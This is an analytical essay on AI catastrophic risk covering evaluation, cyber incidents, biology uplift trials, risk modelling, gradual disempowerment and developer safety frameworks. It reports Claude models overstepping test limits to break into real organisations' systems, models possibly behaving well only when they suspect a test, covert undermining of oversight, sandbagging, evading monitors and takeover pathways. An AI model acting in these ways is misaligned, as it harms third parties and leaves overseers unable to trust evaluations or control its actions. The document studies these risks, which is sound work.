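A security exercise in 2026 unintentionally produced some evidence from outside simulated environments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

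Nine in 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a true rate under the same conditions of about 11% to 35%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. After its first search missed one of these incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

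Four in 481 million may understate the danger in ordinary use, because in many of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to enter anyone's systems, while nine in 43 may overstate it, because the testers had asked the model to break into a network and had turned off some of its safeguards. To estimate the danger, we would need to know how often a model had the chance to overstep its instructions and how often it did so.

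Compared with a staged crisis, these incidents are better evidence that AI systems can act on the real world in ways their developers did not want. They are much weaker evidence that such behaviour leads to a bid for power. Anthropic judged the actions in its four incidents misaligned, but found that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises". A model that causes harm while doing its assigned task too aggressively is dangerous, but it is different from one whose goal is to escape human control.

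### When a model suspects a test

In one incident, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of harm.

The more common worry is that a model will behave *better* when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that behaves well only when it suspects an evaluation could pass and then misbehave in use.

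An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new model would misbehave in use. A test catches nine out of ten models that would, and never fails a model that wouldn't. If the model passes, the chance that it would misbehave falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. But suppose that a model which would misbehave notices the test 96% of the time and then behaves perfectly. The test now catches only 0.04 × 0.9 = 3.6% of such models, and a pass reduces the chance only to

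(0.1 × 0.964) / (0.1 × 0.964 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.097,

or about 10%, almost exactly where we started.

AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test, or that the model can tell tests from ordinary use. A model that was also suspicious 96% of the time in ordinary use couldn't save its good behaviour for tests. We would need to compare how often Mythos 5.2 is suspicious in the two settings, and then see whether its behaviour changes when it is suspicious.

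Even so, the result makes Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness look out of date. They doubted that earlier experiments had separated real self-knowledge from memory of published tests. That distinction matters for understanding how a model works, but a model that recognises a test from memory could evade it as well as one with real self-knowledge.

### Anthropic's assessment and METR's reply

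*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

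Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more specific than most warnings or reassurances about AI. It lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, interfere with the training of its successors, or run outside the company's control. Anthropic then assesses how likely different kinds of misalignment are, how much harm each would do, and whether people would prevent that harm in time.

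The company accepts that its models have known faults but expects little harm from them. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. If a model did have such misalignment, the company is less confident about containing it, and calls success only "somewhat likely".

Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning an ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If the claim is true, then seeing no serious plot is good evidence that there isn't one. If it is false, the lack of evidence is much less reassuring, and several of the other claims also become weaker. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the models may have such capabilities and may notice tests more often than the company believes.

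METR, a research group that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

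METR's low rating gives little reassurance about more capable models because it depends on the limited abilities of current models rather than on safeguards that would also stop stronger ones.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusion changed. In November METR completed a second review of the danger that AI will speed up AI research, this time with much greater access to the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More capable models may therefore arrive sooner, in which case METR's reason for expecting little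 harm would also stop holding sooner.

### Does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Misuse is easier to study by experiment because researchers can give some people an AI model and compare them with similar people who don't have one. Two 2026 studies did this with harmless or simulated biology tasks and got very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet on difficult biology problems done at a computer. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried with only the internet.

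*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, randomly assigned to use either AI models or only the internet. The main outcome was whether they completed a series of laboratory procedures. Only about nine people did, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

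The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. The trial gives good reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 made novices many times more successful in the laboratory, but it can't rule out a smaller increase that still matters.

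Accurate answers at a computer did not turn into a similar gain at the laboratory bench. This gap between the two results favours the view, which Brent and McKelvey had challenged, that practical skill is a real obstacle, at least for novices using the models of that time. Later models might explain procedures better or notice a user's mistakes from a photograph, and people with laboratory training might gain more from them than novices would. Neither trial shows how many people would attempt an attack or whether public health services would contain it.

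### From steps to a single number

For decades, engineers have combined evidence about separate steps into one estimate. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided a nuclear accident into smaller failures, such as a broken pump, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into an overall estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines why this is so hard for AI, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts.

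The method assumes that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This is easier for a pump, which has a limited number of parts and a fixed job, than for a general-purpose AI system, which works in settings its developers didn't foresee. The AI system's reasoning is hard to inspect, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. The modellers also have to decide how finely to divide each danger, and they have few real outcomes to check the result against.

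Some simpler methods treat the steps as if they were independent. This could be a serious mistake for a chain of safeguards. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. But suppose all three depend on noticing bad behaviour, and there is a 5% chance that a model can hide it. If it can, each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing. The probability of harm is then

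0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.027,

which is about 27 times as high. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities matters so much for the same reason.

A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. When a new test result comes in, the modeller can update the probabilities of everything connected to it. But an event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. There is no data for most of these, so somebody has to ask experts, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

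The other approach starts with a few detailed scenarios and estimates each one. It needs fewer numbers but may miss dangers that none of the scenarios include. Both approaches need better measurements. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

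### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think that governments should not rely on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count similar past events and the second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, but extinction by AI, unlike a heatwave, has no past record and no such theory. The third is personal judgement, and they see no reason for a government to impose burdensome restrictions on people because of someone else's judgement.

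Good forecasting records don't solve this problem, because most forecasting contests barely punish mistakes about rare events. A common penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to events that happen only 0.1% of the time. On average, her penalty is greater than a perfect forecaster's by

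(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads has an extra penalty of 0.1² = 0.01. That is more than 100 times the extra penalty for the first forecaster, whose estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. She could therefore win many contests and still be a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had months to exchange arguments, but the experts' final median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

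In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to unique events. He argues that people need some way to say how likely they think something is, and that "fairly unlikely" is vaguer than "10%" without being better founded. A number doesn't have to show how much evidence lies behind it, any more than the words do. This is a good defence of stating a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still deny that a government should act on the number.

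A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid judging how large the danger is. A government that does nothing because the probabilities are unreliable is behaving as if the danger were too small to justify acting. That judgement also needs support, and there is no record of harmless superintelligent systems to support it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, rather than doing nothing.

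Whether the disagreement matters depends on the policy. A hypothetical reporting rule would remove one thousandth of the extinction risk, and its burden would be justified by a reduction of at least one in a million. The rule would reduce the risk by 30 in a million on the experts' estimate and by 3.8 in a million on the superforecasters', so both groups should support it. A hypothetical long halt to AI development would remove half the risk, but its much greater burden would be justified only by a reduction of at least one percentage point. The halt would reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points on the experts' estimate but only 0.19 on the superforecasters', so a government would have to decide whose judgement to trust.

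## Can a harm with no single decisive event be an identifiable risk?

Human extinction, the subject of those estimates, would be an unmistakable event. Some researchers think AI could also cause a catastrophe without any single decisive event. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve its loans, a ministry might replace its clerks with AI, and an army might replace some of its soldiers. After many thousands of these decisions, people could be left with little say over what happens to them. No single decision would be a disaster, and nobody could identify one as decisive. A sceptic might fairly ask how this differs from saying that an email could lead to a war.

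### Two meanings of "diffuse"

People use "diffuse" both for an influence with no known direction and for a harm made up of many small contributions that push the same way. Only the first resembles the butterfly's flap. One car's exhaust makes no detectable difference to the climate, but scientists know that it contributes to warming, and they can measure how all such emissions together affect the frequency of heatwaves.

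A slight lean in one direction matters more as the contributions multiply. Suppose that each of 10,000 small acts moves some quantity, such as public trust in the news, up or down by one unit, independently of the others. If both directions are equally likely, the expected total is zero. If each act has a 51% chance of moving trust down and a 49% chance of moving it up, the expected total is

10,000 × (0.49 − 0.51) = −200,

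and chance typically shifts this by about √10,000 = 100 either way. With a million acts the expected total is −20,000, and chance typically shifts it by only about 1,000. Someone who watched a few hundred acts could not tell 51% from 50%, but over a million of them trust will almost certainly fall.

So a harm can have a clear direction even when no single contribution to it matters. The difficult part of warning about such a harm from AI is giving a reason to expect the contributions to lean in one direction.

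### Erosion, then a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) uses "decisive" to describe the usual view of AI catastrophe, in which a sudden, enormous event causes it. She also describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many less severe disruptions weaken society's resilience over a long time, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

The decisive and accumulative hypotheses have different causal structures. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system reaches every important part of society, its actions have effects everywhere at once, and each success makes the next one easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, harms begin locally and spread with a delay. AI systems are connected to only some critical services, and changes in markets, governments and the media affect one another.

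Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2035, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos have made people doubt everything they see, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automated trading has made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who trust no source of news cannot agree on what to do, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

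The blackout in this story is a dramatic event, but it is so destructive only because of what came before it. As with a supply chain that has no slack, the weakness may be detectable even if the trigger is not. The accumulative hypothesis becomes testable if someone can measure society's resilience, for example by how quickly hospitals and power companies recover from small failures.

Kasirzadeh calls her scenario a "perfect storm", which she explains is a rare combination of circumstances. This is a weakness, because a catastrophe that needed this exact combination would be very unlikely. Her argument is stronger if many combinations of harms would weaken society and many different shocks could then bring it down. She does not estimate how likely that is. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, but that isn't evidence for either.

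She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so COVID-19, which began as a health crisis in one region, soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks spread, but it gives less support to the claim that recovery would be impossible, because the same connections helped scientists share data and distribute vaccines.

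### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires no single decisive event. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting, going on strike and boycotting companies, but more because these systems have never been able to run without people.

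A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because she earns money too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' share of national income stayed near 60% for over a century. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, so governments have a reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot. Ideas also depend on people, since a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a rough set of notes on the argument, praises this cultural point in particular.

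Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI, unlike earlier machines, may become a cheaper substitute for nearly all human thinking. Competition would then push companies and states to replace people. Wages would shrink as a share of income, governments would rely on taxes from AI profits, and software would do the work of officials and police. People could still vote and protest, but anyone who ignored them would have less to lose.

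This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Carlsmith's premise that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways, and making them perfectly obedient would not refute it.

The closest existing example is the "rentier state", which funds itself with income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Citizens tend to have less influence over such a government, which can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

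The argument leads to two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence over the direction of the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Chin describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which capable, widely used AI displaces workers, who then can't afford what they need to survive. Developers can do little about the later steps, so much of the prevention has to come from how society uses AI and provides for people without work.

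### When people stop checking

Decisions can pass to AI without any change in who formally makes them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to oversee properly, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. In active loss of control, an AI system itself undermines oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing.

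There is some evidence for the first step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In a clinical study, doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users treating the AI as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word.

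These findings all concern individuals. They don't show that institutions would be unable to take decisions back from AI, since a hospital that noticed its doctors losing skill could make them read some scans unaided. The 2025 report said that passive loss of control had received particularly little study and that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". The grades Uuk and colleagues gave 19 studies don't help either, because those studies concern active loss of control.

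### How one danger can raise another

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Adam Bales (2025) argues that assessing the dangers of AI one at a time is a mistake. In a polycrisis, several harms interact and do more total damage than they would separately.

He focuses on harms that weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people who can shield themselves from the damage have less reason to repair it, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

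Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme and lasting power. AI systems might come to make most important decisions while competing on behalf of narrow groups or pursuing crude targets such as economic growth, a situation he calls systemic control loss. Or AI systems might deliberately take over.

Each of these can make another more likely. If a few governments or companies hold most of the power and have delegated much of it to AI, a system needs less capability to seize the rest. A weaker tendency to seek power can also be enough for it to try, because the attempt is less risky. A divided and exhausted society will be slower to notice and respond.

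In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that some AI system attempts a takeover and a 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, so the risk of a successful takeover is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. Doubling the chance of an attempt would raise the risk to 1%, and quadrupling the chance of success would raise it to 2%. If concentrated power did both, the risk would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That is an increase of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 for the two changes made separately.

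But harms can also weaken one another. Bales concedes in his footnotes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, that a crisis might make people more wary of a takeover, and that AI might make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside because he wants to know how badly things could go. His argument gives good reason to study interactions, but it doesn't establish that they make things worse overall. Showing that would require comparing the effects in both directions, as Hansson's test of alternative effects requires.

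### What a gradual claim needs

A claim about gradual harm needs a direction, or it is no better than the story about the email. It also needs a mechanism that would work in many circumstances, whichever company builds the AI and whoever is in office. Finally, it needs a measurable quantity that changes between the first small steps and the harm. Without one, nobody could tell whether the process was under way until it was too late to stop it.

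The claim that AI will weaken citizens' bargaining power by making their labour less necessary can meet all three requirements. Its direction is clear, and its mechanism is that AI weakens the threat to stop working. Suppose a month's strike would cost a company $80 million. The company would pay up to that amount to avoid the strike. If AI could do most of the strikers' work, so that the strike cost only $10 million, the workers could not win more than $10 million by threatening it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of the strike or the company, and a similar calculation applies to a government that relies on taxes from wages.

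Several quantities would show whether this was happening, including workers' share of national income, the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages, and how much output continues during a strike. Wages could mislead, since rising wages would fit both Kulveit and colleagues' theory and the view that nothing is wrong. In their simplified model, wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the tasks that AI can't do, and then collapse before automation is complete.

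The evidence so far is mixed. According to the 2026 report, studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell among young workers but held steady or rose among older ones. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. These results don't show a general fall in the need for human labour, but they can't rule out a later one, because they cover AI systems much less capable than those of late 2026.

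Three findings would count against the claim:

- AI does a growing share of existing work, but workers' share of income holds steady for many years because new jobs for people keep appearing.
- Workers' share of income falls a long way, but strikes, protests and elections change what governments do as often as before.
- Governments that get little of their money from taxing wages treat their citizens as well as otherwise similar governments do.

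Norway already offers some evidence of the third kind, since it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. Defenders of the claim can answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that both cases come from states that still need human workers, officials and soldiers for almost everything. That answer is reasonable, but it makes rentier states imperfect evidence for the claim too.

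### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that worsens the danger and leave out resistance that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

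He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union's stronger protections for workers might soften the shock, and China's government might restrict AI that threatened its control. Fear of advanced AI could change how it develops before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A single smooth worldwide decline therefore seems unlikely to him.

This is a good reason to lower the probability of such a decline, but it is a weaker objection to the mechanism itself. Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts to push back, and argue that solving the problem in one place can move it to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did, and countries that restrict AI may lose ground to those that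 don't. Owning a share of the wealth wouldn't necessarily protect people either, since England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Jedlička's historical examples come from times when employers needed workers. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts. If the argument is right, this kind of leverage will shrink, and resistance would have its best chance while human labour is still necessary. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that there is "no assurance" that societies will correct themselves again. The conflict he expects could also be very destructive.

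### Is the argument too loose, and would the loss last?

A second complaint is that these scenarios are too vague to test. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that the accumulative model is too complicated to predict anything by arguing that its complexity is an advantage because it makes the model more realistic. This answer is unsatisfactory because a realistic model can still fit any outcome. She makes a better suggestion when she proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact, and she accepts that researchers have yet to identify signs that a system is approaching collapse.

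Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. But they list as an open question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Until someone answers it, a politician who uses AI to draft a better law could count as evidence either for disempowerment or against it. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment even in the much narrower field of military AI. Studies over many years might then detect it early. The narrower claim about bargaining power partly avoids this problem, because economists already know how to measure workers' share of income.

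Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and also lose every realistic means of getting it back. A measurement of how little influence people have today says nothing about the second condition. If they had even a 1% chance each year of recovering it, the probability that they would do so within 300 years would be

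1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A permanent loss would require that yearly chance to fall almost to zero and stay there.

Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect the loss to last. Past oppressive systems relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The population could also revolt as a last resort. A state that had automated police and soldiers and could predict unrest and stop it early might make revolt impossible. This explains how a loss could last, but it doesn't show that such a state would be stable for centuries, or that all states would become like it.

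Uuk and colleagues describe a classification that separates how severe a loss of control is from how hard it is to reverse. A severe loss that people could reverse would not be an existential catastrophe, but fifty years without political influence would be a very great harm. A government therefore has reason to track how far it depends on its citizens' work and taxes, even if nobody can show that their loss of influence would be permanent.

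## How do developers and lawmakers decide which pathways count?

A company that is about to release an AI model can't test it for every harm to which it might contribute, so it needs a rule for deciding which harms to look for. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in its version of April 2026, covers a danger only if it meets four criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and describe at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
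- **Catastrophic.** The outcome would do devastating harm on a large scale, and the harm might be irreversible.
- **Net new.** Without general-purpose AI, existing tools would not let the same kind of person bring about the outcome at the same scale and cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because they have no practical way to repair it.

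The email that leads to a war fails the first criterion. A simulation, unlike a story, would have to include the colleague, her train and the minister's mood, and slightly different details would lead to peace instead of war.

"Net new" serves much the same purpose as Hansson's test of alternative causes. It doesn't require the harm to be new. Suppose AI reduces the cost of breaking into a certain kind of company network from $5 million to $50,000. Criminals broke into networks before AI, but many more of them can afford to at the lower price, so the danger can still qualify.

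The last criterion leaves out many harms. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable", and assigns them to its other safety processes. This makes sense for harms that people can undo, because the company can withdraw the model when the damage starts to show, but less sense for harms that are slow and permanent.

Meta doesn't seem to apply the criterion very strictly. One outcome on its list is a large financial loss from automated scams, including those where a criminal first befriends the victim. Such losses build up over many victims. But Meta can test whether a model has the abilities these scams require, such as running tens of thousands of realistic fake accounts. In practice, being able to test for a danger may matter more than how suddenly it arrives.

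### Essential factors, material factors and lost control

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, focused mainly on models that could "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, meaning they would be an essential controlling factor in it. The 2026 version focuses mostly on models that would "substantially contribute" to one, meaning they would be a material factor. A model that cut the planning of an attack from two years to two months would meet the new standard but perhaps not the old one, since the attackers could have managed without the model.

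More models can now trigger Meta's rules, but the company has also loosened the restrictions that follow. Previously, it would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level and would not release one that reached the "high" level. It may now proceed in both cases if its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

The new version adds loss of control, which it treats differently from weapons and cyberattacks. Meta looks for two failures that many of the pathways to harm would have to include: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. It does this rather than list the harms an uncontrolled system might do, because many of them "may not be reasonably foreseeable". One of its tests checks whether a model can carry out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given. If it can, harder tests check whether it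 can do so without its monitors detecting it.

This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that nobody can predict how a superintelligent AI would win. Developers can watch for a step on the pathway without knowing what the AI would do next. However, the approach skips the end of the pathway. Meta says in a footnote that it assumes catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an uncontrolled system stopped performing as intended, but that step needs evidence as much as the earlier ones do.

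### OpenAI's extra criterion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses nearly the same criteria and credits Meta for some of the thinking behind them. It sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To decide whether a danger is new, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also looks for "a credible pathway to extreme harm" and for effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible.

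OpenAI also requires the danger to be measurable, meaning that it can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm. A company can hardly set a threshold for something it can't measure. Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Dangers that are hard to measure may be just as large, so OpenAI keeps a second list of abilities to study, including deliberately doing badly on safety tests and surviving without human help.

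A measurable threshold can change what a company does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The company had already paused some training and put its largest planned run of one kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

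Axios also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The company may have good reasons, since it knows much more about such models than it did when it wrote most of the document. But a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can change it as its models reach it.

### What twelve frameworks leave out

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

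Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified before. They concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no defined process for noticing a new kind of threat. All of the companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

If a company leaves a danger off its list without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it thought the danger improbable, couldn't measure it, or expected someone else to deal with it. Only the first reason suggests that people needn't worry. When a company publishes its criteria, as Meta has, critics can at least ask which one a danger fails.

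Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. An outsider can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a record of changes. Meta's 2026 framework includes such a record, which lists the softened rules along with the stricter ones. The scores measure only what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

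### Compared with what?

"Net new" is a simple test of marginal, or added, risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a fuller method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about AI models that anyone can download and modify. It has six steps, which are easiest to follow with an invented example about hospitals:

1. **Identify the threat.** Criminals might use a downloadable model to find flaws in hospital software.
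2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Without the model, criminals break into 100 hospitals a year.
3. **Look at existing defences.** Security software already blocks most known attacks, and will go on blocking them whether or not an AI model had a part in them.
4. **Find evidence of the added risk.** With the model, the number of break-ins rises to 130, so the model adds 30.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against it.** If hospitals use the same model to find and repair their own flaws, they prevent 20 break-ins, which leaves an increase of 10.
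6. **State the assumptions.** The estimate assumes that hospitals install the repairs promptly and that the criminals had no other model to use.

A critic who stops at the fourth step will report 30 extra break-ins, and a defender who goes on to the fifth will report 10. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues thought many disagreements about misuse arose because studies had covered different steps. They concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They did not find that the risk was low, and models have become far more capable since. The laboratory trials with novices supply the kind of evidence the fourth step requires.

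Companies have since added marginal risk to their frameworks, but they measure it against different baselines. Meta's baseline is a world without general-purpose AI, and OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues report that several companies measure the risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack by another 0.2 percentage points. Each company can truthfully say that it added only 0.2 points to the risk from models its competitors had already released. But compared with the tools of 2021, the fifth model raises the probability by one percentage point. A sixth company whose model matched the fifth could say that it added nothing.

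The sixth company may be right that the danger would have been no lower if it alone had held back. But a government that can restrain all six needs a fixed baseline, because it has to compare the world with their models to a world without those models.

### California's definition

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will "materially contribute" to a great harm.

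- **Foreseeable and material.** The law defines neither word, though courts already use foreseeability to limit liability. "Material" suggests a risk large enough to matter. Neither word requires the harm to be likely.
- **Materially contribute.** The model need not be the only cause or the main one. It presumably has to do more than delay a user who then misses a train.
- **Size.** The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property.
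- **A single incident.** All of this harm must arise from one incident.
- **Listed conduct.** In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

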